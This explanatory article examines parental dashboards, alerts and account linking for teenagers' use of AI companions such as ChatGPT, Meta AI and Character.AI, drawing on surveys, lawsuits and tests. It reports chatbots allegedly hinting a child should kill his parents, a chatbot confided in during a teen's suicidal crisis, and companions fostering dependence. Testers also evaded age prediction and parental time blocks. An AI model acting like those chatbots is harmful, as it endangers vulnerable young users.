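# Parental oversight dashboards for AI companions and the limits of proxy supervision

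## AI companions, parents and supervision at a distance

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support, roleplay or romance. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. On Character.AI, the most popular of these services among teenagers, users talk to invented or borrowed characters. But a general assistant like OpenAI's ChatGPT also becomes a companion when a lonely fifteen-year-old confides in it every night. Torney (2025) defined companions the same way in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. So a parent cannot tell from an app's name whether a child is using it as a companion.

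Several companies now offer parental dashboards, which are the settings, activity reports and alerts that a service gives a parent about a child's account. Parent and child usually have to connect their accounts first, which makes the child's a linked account. Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, then shows the parent "topic insights", a list of subjects the child raised with its assistant, Meta AI, but not the messages themselves. Meta and OpenAI both send parent alerts, which warn that a child's conversation may show a serious danger such as suicidal intent. The parent takes no part in the conversation and depends on what the company's systems detect and pass on.

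### How many children, and how many parents know

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, summarizes the newest US figures, which come from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It reports that 77% of teenagers and nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion in their free time. Among nine-year-olds, the figure was 36%, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

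How many of these children have a companion is harder to establish, because estimates depend on how the question is worded. Torney told the senators that 72% of teenagers had used one, a figure from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). In that survey of 1,060 teenagers, 52% also said they used companions at least a few times a month. The questionnaire defined companionship broadly, with examples that included chatting about your day or anything on your mind, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covered narrower uses. In that Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers, conducted in autumn 2025, 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

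Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of the children aged 9 to 17 who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 13% did so at least weekly. Of all the children surveyed, 5% would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person, but among the least happy children the figure was 16%. It seems fairly common for children to try a chatbot for this, but only a minority rely on one, and unhappy children are overrepresented in that minority.

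The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found the same pattern among more than 5,500 students in schools enrolled in its programs. Those who turned to AI for companionship or emotional support had poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show which causes which. The direction of causation may matter less to a supervising parent than to a researcher, since a warning sign could appear in these conversations either way.

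Many parents don't know that the conversations exist. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, put the question to the parents of the same 1,458 teenagers. Of these parents, 51% said their teen used chatbots, 18% said no, and about three in ten were unsure. Of the teenagers, 64% said they did. Even if every parent who answered yes was right, 13 of every 64 teenage users, a fifth, had a parent who did not know. If some of those parents guessed wrong, the share is higher. (An older figure, that only 37% of parents knew, dates from 2024.)

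Parents may also know that a child uses a chatbot without knowing what the child uses it for. About four in ten of the Pew parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots, and only 18% would be comfortable with their teen getting emotional support from one. A teenager who senses that disapproval has a reason to keep quiet. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who asked, 63% had told nobody. The sample runs up to age 21 and the oldest group sought such advice most, so the figure for minors alone could differ. Disclosure was also low in Common Sense Media's 2026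 survey, which included younger children. About one in six chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen a chatbot produce something they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

### Who sees what

Five parties have some part in the supervision, and each has a different view.

The child knows both sides of the conversation and its context, such as whether a dark remark was a joke, what happened at school that day, and which other apps are on the phone. The AI system has the text and any memory of earlier chats that the company has given it. The company can search conversations on its own service and may have an estimate of the child's age, but it can't see what the child types into a competitor's product. At OpenAI and Meta, a human reviewer reads what the detection software flags before any alert goes to the parent. The parent sees the least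 of the conversation, and neither company's dashboard includes transcripts.

Under this arrangement, the reviewer who reads the child's words has never met the child. The parent knows, for example, whether the child exaggerates when tired, and would understand the words better than anyone, but doesn't have access to them.

A parent in the room can watch the exchange and the child's face as it happens, and can ask a question or close the laptop. In proxy supervision, the supervisor is absent from the interaction and judges it from reports, samples or alerts made by others. The proxy supervisor learns less, learns it later, and receives only what someone else decided was worth passing on. When no alert comes, the parent cannot tell whether nothing happened or the system missed it.

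*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what parents miss from outside the chat. It compares 1,489 posts about AI companions from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. Teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, parents in 5%. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. The researchers attribute the gap to how visible each kind of use is. Parents can notice hours of late-night chatting without opening the app, and they can quickly spot explicit messages if they scroll through the chat. A teenager's complaints about a quarrel at school are harder to notice because they read like ordinary conversation. The percentages deserve little weight, since people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of families and 139 posts is not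 many. But the explanation is plausible without them, and if it is right, parents are unlikely to notice emotional reliance unaided.

In research on families and media, "parental mediation" means the ways parents manage a child's media use, such as discussing it, restricting it, monitoring it or taking part. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, parents mostly described restricting (39%) and monitoring (37%), and rarely described taking part (3%).

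AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help a supervisor judge an AI system whose work they cannot fully check. A parent with a dashboard faces a version of this problem, but has to understand a child as well as the AI.

### From lawsuits to dashboards

Parental dashboards for AI companions followed deaths and lawsuits. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. In December a second suit alleged that one of the company's chatbots had hinted to a child that he should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Character.AI introduced reports for parents in March 2025. The reports cover a child's activity and time on the service, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

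In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Raine had started using ChatGPT for his education, but according to Torney, he gradually began to use it for emotional support and repeatedly confided in it while in crisis. Torney also pointed out that Raine had a paid account. OpenAI therefore had payment details and could have built a way to contact his family, but it had not done so.

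OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025. According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*, a parent could invite a teenager aged 13 to 17 to connect accounts, change the teenager's settings, and receive an alert if a human reviewer judged a conversation dangerous. The teenager could unlink the accounts at any time.

Character.AI then barred under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters, starting November 25, 2025. Robb connects the ban to the lawsuits. Minors could still make videos and stories on the platform. The ban does not rely on parents, but its effectiveness depends on how well the company can identify minors, and it does not stop children from using companions on other services.

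Meta introduced its topic lists in April 2026, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The lists cover the past seven days and hold at most ten topics, and Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* adds that the teenager can see them too. On July 16, Meta added parent alerts about suicide and self-harm in the same countries except Brazil, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* reported that a person reviews every alert before it goes out. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says the company alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. In late October,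 Meta brought parent alerts to Facebook, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company moves users into it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Stricter content rules apply whether or not a parent is involved. Alerts to parents, which now also cover eating disorders, still go only to those with a linked account.

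### Five steps between a danger and a parent's help

Suppose a child tells a chatbot something that a parent would urgently want to know. For an alert to protect that child, five things have to go right:

1. Parent and child have linked their accounts.
2. The child has the conversation on the linked account.
3. The company's system, including any reviewer, detects the danger.
4. The alert reaches the parent, and the parent reads it.
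5. What the parent does next helps.

Each step matters only if the ones before it succeeded, so the chance that the whole chain works is a product of conditional probabilities. Write L for linking, U for use of the linked account, D for detection, A for an alert that arrives and gets read, and H for a response that helps. The vertical bar means "given that". For a child in danger:

P(protection) = P(L) × P(U | L) × P(D | L, U) × P(A | L, U, D) × P(H | L, U, D, A)

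In an example with invented numbers, 100 children are in danger. Thirty have linked accounts, and 24 of those have the relevant conversation on those accounts. The system detects 18 of the 24, about 14 parents read the alert, and about 10 respond in a way that helps. Every step after the first succeeds at least 70% of the time, but about 90 children still get no help through this system. A perfect detector would raise the number helped from 10 to about 13. Doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to about 20, provided the new families behaved like the existing ones.

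The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps may not be independent. Parents who link accounts unprompted are probably more attentive than those who do so after repeated reminders from an app, so a campaign that doubles linking could lower the figures at steps four and five. The problem is worse at the second step. Perhaps 80% of children with linked accounts do nearly all their chatting there, but a child who is planning something and wants to hide it from a parent has a strong reason to be in the other 20%. The alert is meant for that child, so multiplying averages taken over all children would overestimate how well it works.

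A child in trouble may talk about it on several nights, which gives a detector more than one chance to catch it. A detector that catches 75% of such conversations would catch at least one of three about 98% of the time if its misses were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misses a child's slang on Monday will likely miss it again on Tuesday. Repeated conversations don't help at all if nobody has linked the child's account, which alone excludes 70 of the 100 children in the example above from supervision.

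The formula covers only the benefits that come from alerts. A dashboard might also help by prompting a conversation over dinner, or through a time limit that gets a child to bed. The formula's last factor also counts helpful responses without subtracting harmful ones. An alert can leave a child worse off if the parent reacts with fury or is the person the child was afraid of.

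## Linking accounts, and the children who stay outside

A parent cannot supervise a teenager's account on ChatGPT or Instagram unless the teenager agrees. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. Character.AI's reports for parents, introduced before the company barred minors from open-ended chat, also required both to take part, but only the teenager could start the process. The table is based on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Meta's *Set up supervision* and, for Character.AI, Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI’s New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, which describes a test with a decoy teenager's account.

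| | ChatGPT | Meta | Character.AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the invitation | Parent or teen | Parent or teen | Teen |
| Who has to accept | The other one | The other one | Parent |
| Supervising adults per teen | One | One | One or more |
| Who can end supervision | Parent or teen | Parent or teen | Teen |

All three companies tell the parent if the teenager ends supervision, but the parent can't restore the link alone. On ChatGPT, the parent also stops receiving alerts and loses control of the settings. If the parent had switched off Health, a feature that can use the teenager's health data, the teenager can switch it back on. Meta also lets teenagers change which adult supervises them, and it ends supervision if the parent or child blocks the other.

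The limit of one adult per teenager is awkward for separated parents. If a child alternates weeks between two homes, only one parent gets the alerts, and the child may be with the other parent when one arrives.

The companies differ most in how they check that the adult is the parent. An OpenAI representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company runs "several checks" on a parent who asks to link, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, but did not say what the checks are. They can take several hours, though the representative said linking is often much faster. OpenAI's help page warns that alerts may not work for up to a few hours after linking. So a parent who asks to link at ten in the evening because a child seems desperate may have no working alerts until the next morning.

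Under rules Instagram published in 2024, a teenager who had sent the invitation had to confirm that the right person had accepted it. Character.AI asked the adult to click "Agree" in an email. The click also counted as a statement that the adult was the parent, but it proves very little about who clicked.

These checks apply only to families that try to link accounts. OpenAI's policy requires every user under 18 to have a parent's permission, but according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), nothing at sign-up verifies it. A 15-year-old can open an account and use it for years without involving an adult.

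### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

ChatGPT asks new users for their age and takes their word for it. Some of them lie, so OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). This software moves suspected minors into ChatGPT for Teens, the teen mode. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation.

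An estimate that a user is under 18 overrides the date of birth the user entered. An adult who is put in teen mode by mistake can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

This procedure corrects mistakes about adults much better than mistakes about children. Adults wrongly placed in the teen mode receive an email about the change, run into the restrictions, and have good reason to complain. A 14-year-old whom the software mistakes for an adult loses the protections but has no reason to report the error. OpenAI therefore probably hears about far more misjudged adults than misjudged children.

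The Youth AI Safety Institute tested for this error in the same assessment as parent alerts. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, summer camp, the start of puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from a parent. In some chats they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen mode.

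Some of its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and even gave the right age, but the account kept its adult settings. The institute worries that parents who see such replies will assume the teen protections are on.

The test shows that a child can state their age plainly for a week and still have an adult account, but not how often this happens. The institute used only a handful of accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of OpenAI's signals may need more than a week of use to become informative. Adults playing 13-year-olds may also write differently from real 13-year-olds. OpenAI calls age prediction "not perfect" and says it keeps refining the system. An error rate would settle much of this, but *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky, 2026) listed OpenAI's ability to detect false ages among the things that outsiders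 did not know.

Age prediction matters even to families that have already linked accounts, because ChatGPT ends the link when it identifies the teenager as an adult. It notifies both parent and child, and the alerts stop. If the child is actually 16, the parent can't correct the mistake. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* advises parents to talk with the teenager, since only the account holder can complete the age check. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to complete it.

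### How many families link

The best figures come from social media and are several years old. The Washington Post's 2024 report *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*, as quoted by Social Media Today, cited interviews with unnamed people who said that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. It added that child-safety experts inside Meta had long warned against relying on such features because so few families used them.

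Snapchat's figure was lower still. Its parent company, Snap (2024), told the US Senate in written answers that about 400,000 teenagers had a linked parent. An average of 60 million people aged 13 to 17 used Snapchat each day in 2023, so roughly one in 150 had a linked parent. The true share was probably smaller, since some teenagers with accounts don't use the app every day.

Adoption has grown since then, at least at Meta. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reported that the number of US teenagers under supervision had more than doubled since the previous year, and Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) repeated the claim in May. Neither announcement gives the starting number, so the share of teenagers under supervision could have risen from 2% to about 4%, or from 10% to about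 20%. Meta has also made linking easier. A single invitation now covers Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and Horizon, its virtual-reality service, according to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*.

There seems to be no public figure for the number of linked ChatGPT accounts. Torney and Radesky listed it as unknown in August 2026, almost a year after OpenAI introduced linking.

In the invented example of 100 children in danger, 30 had linked accounts and about 10 got help. At Instagram's 2022 linking rate, fewer than 10 would have linked accounts, and about three would get help if every later step worked as well as before. At Snapchat's rate, the expected number helped would be well below one.

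Surveys of parents suggest that supervision is more common. In Ipsos (2023), 29% of parents whose children used video or image sharing apps said they used parental controls on them, as did 19% of those whose children used chat and thread apps. Rates of linking could still be much lower, because parents may count a phone's own settings as parental controls or overstate how much they supervise.

No study seems to have compared families that link AI accounts with those that don't. The nearest evidence is the reasons parents gave Ipsos for not using controls. Most (60%) said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% didn't know about the tools, and 13% thought the tools were ineffective. The trust may well be deserved, but a child with good judgment can still become suicidal. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot also have no reason to look for the controls.

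### What a linked account misses

A linked account covers only what the child does while signed in to it. When Harrison Dupré tested Character.AI, she signed the decoy teenager out of the linked account and into a second one without parental reports, and the "parent" got no immediate notice. The new account required only a working email address. Torney and Radesky raise the same concern about teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in or with a false age.

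Linked accounts also have gaps. Without unlinking the accounts, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers got around both the hours when a parent had blocked ChatGPT and the hours when a parent had set it to tutor rather than give answers.

Unlinking is thus the only way to avoid oversight that the company reliably reports to the parent. A teenager who wants to keep one conversation private would do better to leave the accounts linked and use another account or a rival company's chatbot. This takes little technical skill, but it is unclear how many teenagers do it. An intact link is therefore weak evidence that the child's important conversations take place on the linked account.

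### Should a teenager have to agree?

Requiring the teenager's consent looks like a weakness, because the teenagers who most need supervision may be the most likely to refuse it, and those who agree can withdraw if things get worse. When Meta expanded its tools in 2023, PBS's *Meta launches new parental supervision tools for Instagram* (2023) noted that many of them required both minors and parents to opt in, which raised doubts about how effective they could be. Meta's current rules also seem inconsistent, since a supervised teenager needs a parent's approval to loosen a stricter setting for Meta AI but can leave supervision altogether without it.

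Companies also have no technical need to ask for a child's agreement. Meta automatically enrolls children aged 10 to 12 in supervision when they get a Horizon account, and asks for agreement only from age 13. A parent could reasonably wonder why a 13-year-old's refusal should count so much more than a 12-year-old's.

Privacy is one reason to ask for a teenager's consent before linking accounts. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI promised to share only the information needed to protect a teenager's safety, even in an emergency. Asking first fits that promise because it rules out secret monitoring. It also gives children some protection against an adult who falsely claims to be their parent, or a parent who is a danger to them.

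There is a practical argument too, and I think it is the stronger one for older teenagers.

A parent can impose supervision on one account, but a teenager who resents it can open another or switch to a different app. A teenager who has agreed to it has less reason to leave. On this view, taking away teenagers' right to refuse would produce more linked accounts, but teenagers would use many of the new ones only for homework questions. The argument is weaker for a 13-year-old, who may have fewer alternatives and less experience in finding them. It also depends on how many reluctant teenagers would go to the trouble of switching, which nobody seems to have measured.

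Companies can also give teenagers a reason to want the link by offering them a chance at more freedom, while the parent gets the alerts. On Meta's apps, if a parent declines a supervision request from a teenager under 16, the teenager can't change their safety settings until they turn 16. ChatGPT has a milder version, in which teenagers can't switch off the sensitive-content filter themselves, but a linked parent may be able to.

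The dispute over consent concerns only families in which the parent asks to link accounts and the teenager refuses. If the reasons parents gave Ipsos also apply to chatbots, many more families remain unlinked because the parent never asks. The Youth AI Safety Institute's recommendations would reach those families. It wants OpenAI either to extend some form of notification or help to teenagers without a linked parent, or to require linking to use ChatGPT. Mandatory linking would include parents who trust their teenagers and parents who had never heard of the controls. But it would apply only to users OpenAI recognizes as minors, so a 13-year-old with an account registered to a 19-year-old would still have no supervising parent.

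## What parents are shown

After a family links its accounts, the parent depends on a report the company designed. Character.AI's reports showed time spent, and Meta's show conversation topics. OpenAI tells parents almost nothing about a teenager's conversations unless its reviewers see danger. None of these companies shows parents the messages.

### Time, topics and alerts

Character.AI sent parents their teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters the teenager talked to most, and the time spent with each. A parent could learn that a child spent two hours a night with one character, but not whether the two were writing a detective story or discussing whether the child should run away. The character's name might offer a hint, since "Psychologist" suggests a different conversation from "Batman".

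Meta sorts a teenager's prompts into broad topics. Its help page lists 16, including Academics, Relationships and Vehicles. In the page's examples, a request to explain photosynthesis appears as Academics, and a request for an easy after-school snack appears as Lifestyle. If a teenager asks how to cheer up a friend whose siblings ignore him, the parent sees Relationships. A greeting alone is too short to sort, so it produces no topic.

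When a parent taps a topic, Meta shows every category it can contain, whichever one the teenager raised, so the list adds no detail about the conversation. Health and Well-being, for instance, covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A child with a sprained ankle and a child trying to stop taking pills would produce the same entry, and the first child's parent might worry about drugs for no reason.

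Such a list can tell a parent very little. If it shows at most ten of 16 topics, there are 58,651 possible lists, counting the empty one. If the order of the topics means nothing, a week's list carries just under 16 bits of information, the space a computer uses to store two letters of plain text. A week of nightly chats can run to many thousands of words.

The lists are vague on purpose. Meta presents them as a way to start a conversation and advises parents to look at them together with the teenager. In one of the questions it developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center, the parent names a topic from the list and asks what has been on the teenager's mind. A word like "Relationships" is probably enough for that question, but it is much less useful for noticing that something is wrong. Meta's parent alerts cover only suicide and self-harm.

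According to Meta's April announcement, Meta AI does not discuss suicide, eating disorders, romance or sex with teenagers, but the list of topics shown to parents includes the topic of a question even if the chatbot declined to answer it. This is useful because a question can matter whatever the reply was. Parents don't see the replies, though, so they can't tell from the list whether the chatbot answered.

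At first, each list covered Meta AI inside only one of Meta's other apps, and parents couldn't see topics from the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that Meta began to change this on October 5, 2026. Parents can now see a week of topics from that app too, and can choose a stricter setting that further limits what the chatbot will discuss. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the extension as global. The lists don't cover Meta's AI characters, because teenagers can't currently talk to them. An update to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced that Meta was pausing teenagers' access until a new version was ready.

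OpenAI gives parents more settings but less information. A linked parent can switch off voice mode, image generation or memory, and can set hours when ChatGPT won't work. But parents can't read the teenager's conversations or monitor them in real time, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, which describes no record of topics or time spent. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT* (Keverenge, 2026) listed much the same features: quiet hours, control over settings, and limited safety alerts. In a week without an alert, a parent may not know whether the teenager used ChatGPT.

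In each alert, OpenAI tells the parent what kind of danger it detected, what action it took on the account, and where to find help. Since July 2026, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI says it does not intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger, or abstract questions.

Google tells parents less. According to its help page, a parent has to switch on its chatbot, Gemini, before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account, and gets an email when the child first opens it. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported in November that Gemini had no way to tell parents what a child discussed. Google seems to be building one, however, because Schenck found unreleased text in its Android app telling the child that a parent will get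 a notification if Gemini detects chats about self-harm. Companies sometimes abandon features at this stage, and the text does not show what the parent would see.

Other companies mostly offer switches and timers. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara et al., 2026) reviews several of these controls and describes them as mainly coarse, since they determine whether, when and where a child can use AI. Amazon's Alexa+ Kids lets parents set and monitor limits on content and time, and Microsoft lets them block its Copilot chatbot. In January 2024, Snap gave parents a switch that stops Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, from replying to their teenager. Blocking a chatbot doesn't show parents why their child wanted to talk to it.

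### Transcripts and summaries

Some educational products show parents entire conversations. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that makes online lessons, launched its tutoring chatbot Khanmigo in 2023 with chat histories that parents and teachers could read. Children know that a tutor is for schoolwork, so they may have less to hide there than in a companion app.

Parents sometimes get transcripts more simply, by picking up the child's phone. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, supervision most often meant reading chat logs, sometimes after a crisis. One parent searched a child's phone after a self-harm incident and found a companion app. This method needs no linked account and works with any company's chatbot, but it fails if the child deletes messages, as another parent knew their daughter was doing.

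An AI-written summary would give parents more detail than a topic list but less than a transcript. A language model would read the conversations and describe them in a few sentences. Google now has something similar for general device use, a Gemini-powered assistant that helps parents understand their children's screen time and adjust the controls (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). A summary of a child's chats would be much more sensitive, and its value would depend on the instructions the company gave the model. A company that summarizes conversations with its own chatbot also has a reason to leave out the chatbot's mistakes.

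### What parents and experts ask for

Driscoll and colleagues asked 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 what they would want to know about their children's conversations with a chatbot. A language model wrote a large set of exchanges between children and a chatbot, four parents helped judge how realistic they were, and the researchers kept 12. Most looked harmless at first glance, such as one in which a child asks whether they can climb onto the roof to see the stars better. For each exchange, the 24 parents explained whether it worried them, how the chatbot should have answered, and what they would want to be told about it.

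The parents' preferences varied in how involved they wanted to be and how much of the content they wanted to see. These preferences do not always go together. One parent might want an immediate text saying only that the child had asked about drugs, while another might want the full record but open it once a month. Most of the 24 parents wanted alerts about flagged activity, such as a text message when a child asked about something sensitive or potentially concerning. This covers much more than the few dangers that trigger alerts from OpenAI and Meta.

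The parents also worried about the chatbot's replies. Most identified cases where it missed the meaning behind a child's request, for instance by failing to ask what the child intended. Existing reports would rarely reveal this, because Meta's topics come from the teenager's prompts and OpenAI's help page describes detection of worrying prompts. A parent could receive every report these companies send without learning that the chatbot had given the child bad advice.

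The researchers used single exchanges because, in a pilot, parents took three to five times as long to review longer dialogues and raised largely similar concerns. They acknowledge that some harms emerge only after several turns. A parent who sees one question and answer at a time can ask for an alert about that question, but has little reason to ask for a report on how a child has changed over time. The main result, that parents preferred alerts, may therefore be partly due to the method.

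*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) drew on 253 real chat logs donated by eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. The researchers used eight excerpts because some of the full logs took up to 40 minutes to read. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology thought aloud as they read the excerpts, although four of the experts completed only part of the study. The sample is far too small to show how common any view is, but the two groups reasoned differently.

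Parents tended to judge a conversation as high risk as soon as one worrying thing appeared, such as a mention of suicide or flirting. Experts wanted to know how often it happened and for how long, and they worried more about repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. Parents who react to a single remark will have many false alarms, but waiting for a pattern could mean missing a child who mentions suicide only once.

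The groups also disagreed about what parents should be told. Parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. They asked for notifications that explained the context, summaries of risky conversations, and advice on how to raise the subject. Experts preferred that parents be told only about crises. They wanted other safeguards to work directly with the young person, and they wanted stronger links to professional help.

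The experts' two positions are in tension. If the danger lies in a pattern that builds over weeks, a parent who is told only about crises will find out late. Someone else would have to act earlier, and in practice that would often be the chatbot. The participants suggested ways it could help, such as prompting users to reflect or keeping some emotional distance, but that is a lot to expect from a product that may have helped create the dependence.

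Current reports also show little about patterns. Meta's topic list covers only the past seven days, so a parent who wants to compare this month with last month has to remember the earlier lists. Meta's alerts about Facebook searches are a partial exception. Bell reported that they go out when a teenager repeatedly looks for self-harm content, but they track repetition only for that subject.

### What parents notice for themselves

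The Reddit study helps show how much parents would gain from seeing more. Berkane and colleagues began with 3.2 million posts from two forums for teenagers and six for parents, written between January 2023 and July 2026. They searched for product names and terms such as "chatbot", then used a language model to pick out 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions. After initial data cleaning, only about one in 780 posts on the teenagers' forums qualified, compared with one in 2,800 on the parents' forums.

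The researchers then drew up 20 categories and used a second language model to apply them to all the posts. Teenagers most often discussed getting emotional support or advice, which came up in 31% of their posts and 19% of the parents'. Parents most often discussed romantic or sexual use (36%, against 25% for teenagers). Parents also named a companion app less often, in 24% of their posts compared with 49% of the teenagers'. PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, typically because they had just discovered it on a child's phone.

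The risk teenagers raised most was attachment and dependence, which appeared in 19% of their posts, slightly more than the 16% among parents. One teenager described a session of roughly forty hours over two days without food or sleep. About 9% of posts in each group raised the worry that AI would replace human contact. Parents feared that a child would stop talking to them, while teenagers also described losing touch with people their own age.

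What parents can see from outside the chat seems to explain only part of such differences, although the researchers give it as the reason. In their figures, parents mentioned emotional support as a *use* about three-fifths as often as teenagers did, but as a *benefit* less than a fifth as often. If parents simply couldn't see this use, the two gaps should be similar, so it seems that some parents do see it and don't consider it good. Similarly, teenagers' posts mentioned romantic or sexual use fairly often but rarely raised sexual content as a risk, whereas nearly half of the parents' posts did. The groups therefore disagree partly about things they both see, and a dashboard won't settle that disagreement.

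The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. People tend to post on parenting forums when something has gone wrong, which inflates the share of posts about risks. Some of the parents described young children, so the two groups of posts don't cover the same ages. Only seven of the parents' posts (5%) mentioned emotional support as a benefit. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 2.5% to 10%, still well below the teenagers' 27%, but chance is a smaller problem than who chooses to post.

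The language model also coded some categories more reliably than others. Its agreement with human coders, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.87 for romantic or sexual use. It was only 0.57 for emotional support as a benefit, the category in which the study found its most striking gap.

Even so, the idea that some content is easier to notice matters for the design of reports, because it also applies to parents who have a full transcript. A parent who skims a long log for signs of trouble will find the sexual messages but may miss twenty evenings of complaints about school friends. The researchers conclude that parents should talk with their children about how they use companions, and warn against using the results to justify more invasive monitoring.

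### One teenager, six weeks

An invented example shows what this means for each kind of report. Nadia is 15 and falls out with her best friend in September. That week she spends about 20 minutes a night complaining to a chatbot about the quarrel and asking for advice. She also uses it for some homework help and to talk about a film.

By the sixth week she chats for 75 minutes a night, mostly after eleven. She has stopped sitting with her friends at lunch and has turned down a birthday invitation. She tells the chatbot that it is the only one who listens. She never mentions suicide or hurting herself. The table shows roughly what her mother would learn from each report if every format covered the same conversations.

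| Report | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and top characters | 20 minutes a night with one character | 75 minutes a night with the same character |
| Topic insights | School, Entertainment, Relationships | School, Entertainment, Relationships |
| Parent alert | None | None |
| AI-written summary of one week | A quarrel with a friend, homework, a film | Disappointment with friends, homework, a film |
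| AI-written summary that compares weeks | Nothing to compare yet | Longer and later chats, less contact with friends, more reliance on the chatbot |
| Full transcript | More than two hours of chat | Almost nine hours of chat |

The topic list is the same in both weeks. Judging by Meta's examples, Nadia's complaints would count as Relationships, and so would a kind question about how to help somebody else's friend. If she asked why she couldn't sleep, Health and Well-being might also appear, but her mother could easily take that for an interest in fitness. Meta AI might respond to some of Nadia's messages by pointing her to outside help, but the list wouldn't show that.

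No alert goes out, which is correct by the companies' standards. OpenAI's reviewers look for signs of acute distress, and Nadia is lonely but not in immediate danger. A threshold low enough to trigger an alert for her would also trigger alerts for many teenagers who had just had a bad week.

The transcript contains every sign of Nadia's withdrawal, but her mother would have to find them. If her mother reads three times as fast as Nadia chats, the sixth week alone will take nearly three hours. No single evening looks alarming, so she would need to notice that Nadia was angry with one friend in September and had stopped mentioning any others by October. That is hard to see if she opens the log once and searches for frightening words.

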